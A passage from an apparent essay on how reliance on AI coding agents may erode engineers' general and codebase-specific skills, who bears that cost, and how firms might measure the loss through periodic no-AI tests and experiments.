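When general skills fade, engineers bear most of the loss, because it affects every later job. They also paid for most of those skills, according to Catrinescu. She estimates that training one senior professional in the Netherlands costs about €433,000 in tuition, lost earnings and unpaid study, and that the worker bears 93% of it. Much of the total is the assumed value of five hours of study a week for twenty years, so it is very rough. Workers also earned higher pay in return, but they lose out if that premium ends earlier in their careers than they had reason to expect.

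Understanding of a particular codebase, however, is worth little to an engineer who leaves, so engineers have less personal reason to maintain it. The firm that owns the software bears the consequences when nobody can explain its rate limiter during an outage. This reverses Caosun and Aral's usual case. The firm can't rely on engineers' self-interest to preserve this knowledge, so it has to give them time to acquire it.

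If the whole industry stops training people, later employers will face a shortage of experienced engineers. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI depend on experienced people who learned to judge good work before the tools existed, and that too few successors are on the way. A firm that skips training saves the full cost but bears only part of the shortage, because it can try to hire senior engineers trained elsewhere. If every firm does this, there will be none to hire. How serious the shortage becomes again depends on whether firms in the 2030s will still need many people with that judgement, which is uncertain.

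### Why output figures don't reveal it

Managers can't detect these losses by watching output. In Caosun and Aral's model, output rises at first whether AI helps or harms in the long run, so three years of good results could precede either outcome. Battu adds that the ability to handle unfamiliar problems may not be visible while the work stays the same. A team could keep releasing features on schedule until the shop adds a live price feed, and only then discover that nobody knows how the limiter protects the database.

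A manager who relies on engineers' own estimates of the time agents save may overestimate the savings. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which AI help could make tasks feel shorter than they were, because they took less effort.

Caosun and Aral suggest that firms periodically have people work without AI and explain their reasoning, and that part of a manager's bonus depend on how capable the team is several years later. They also propose an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much or how its staff use AI, and tests everyone without it at the start and every six months. A software company could apply this to planning by having some teams write their own plans and others approve an agent's. Because a fall in skill costs the company money only if somebody has to use the skill, the company would also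 need to record the hours spent on later repairs.
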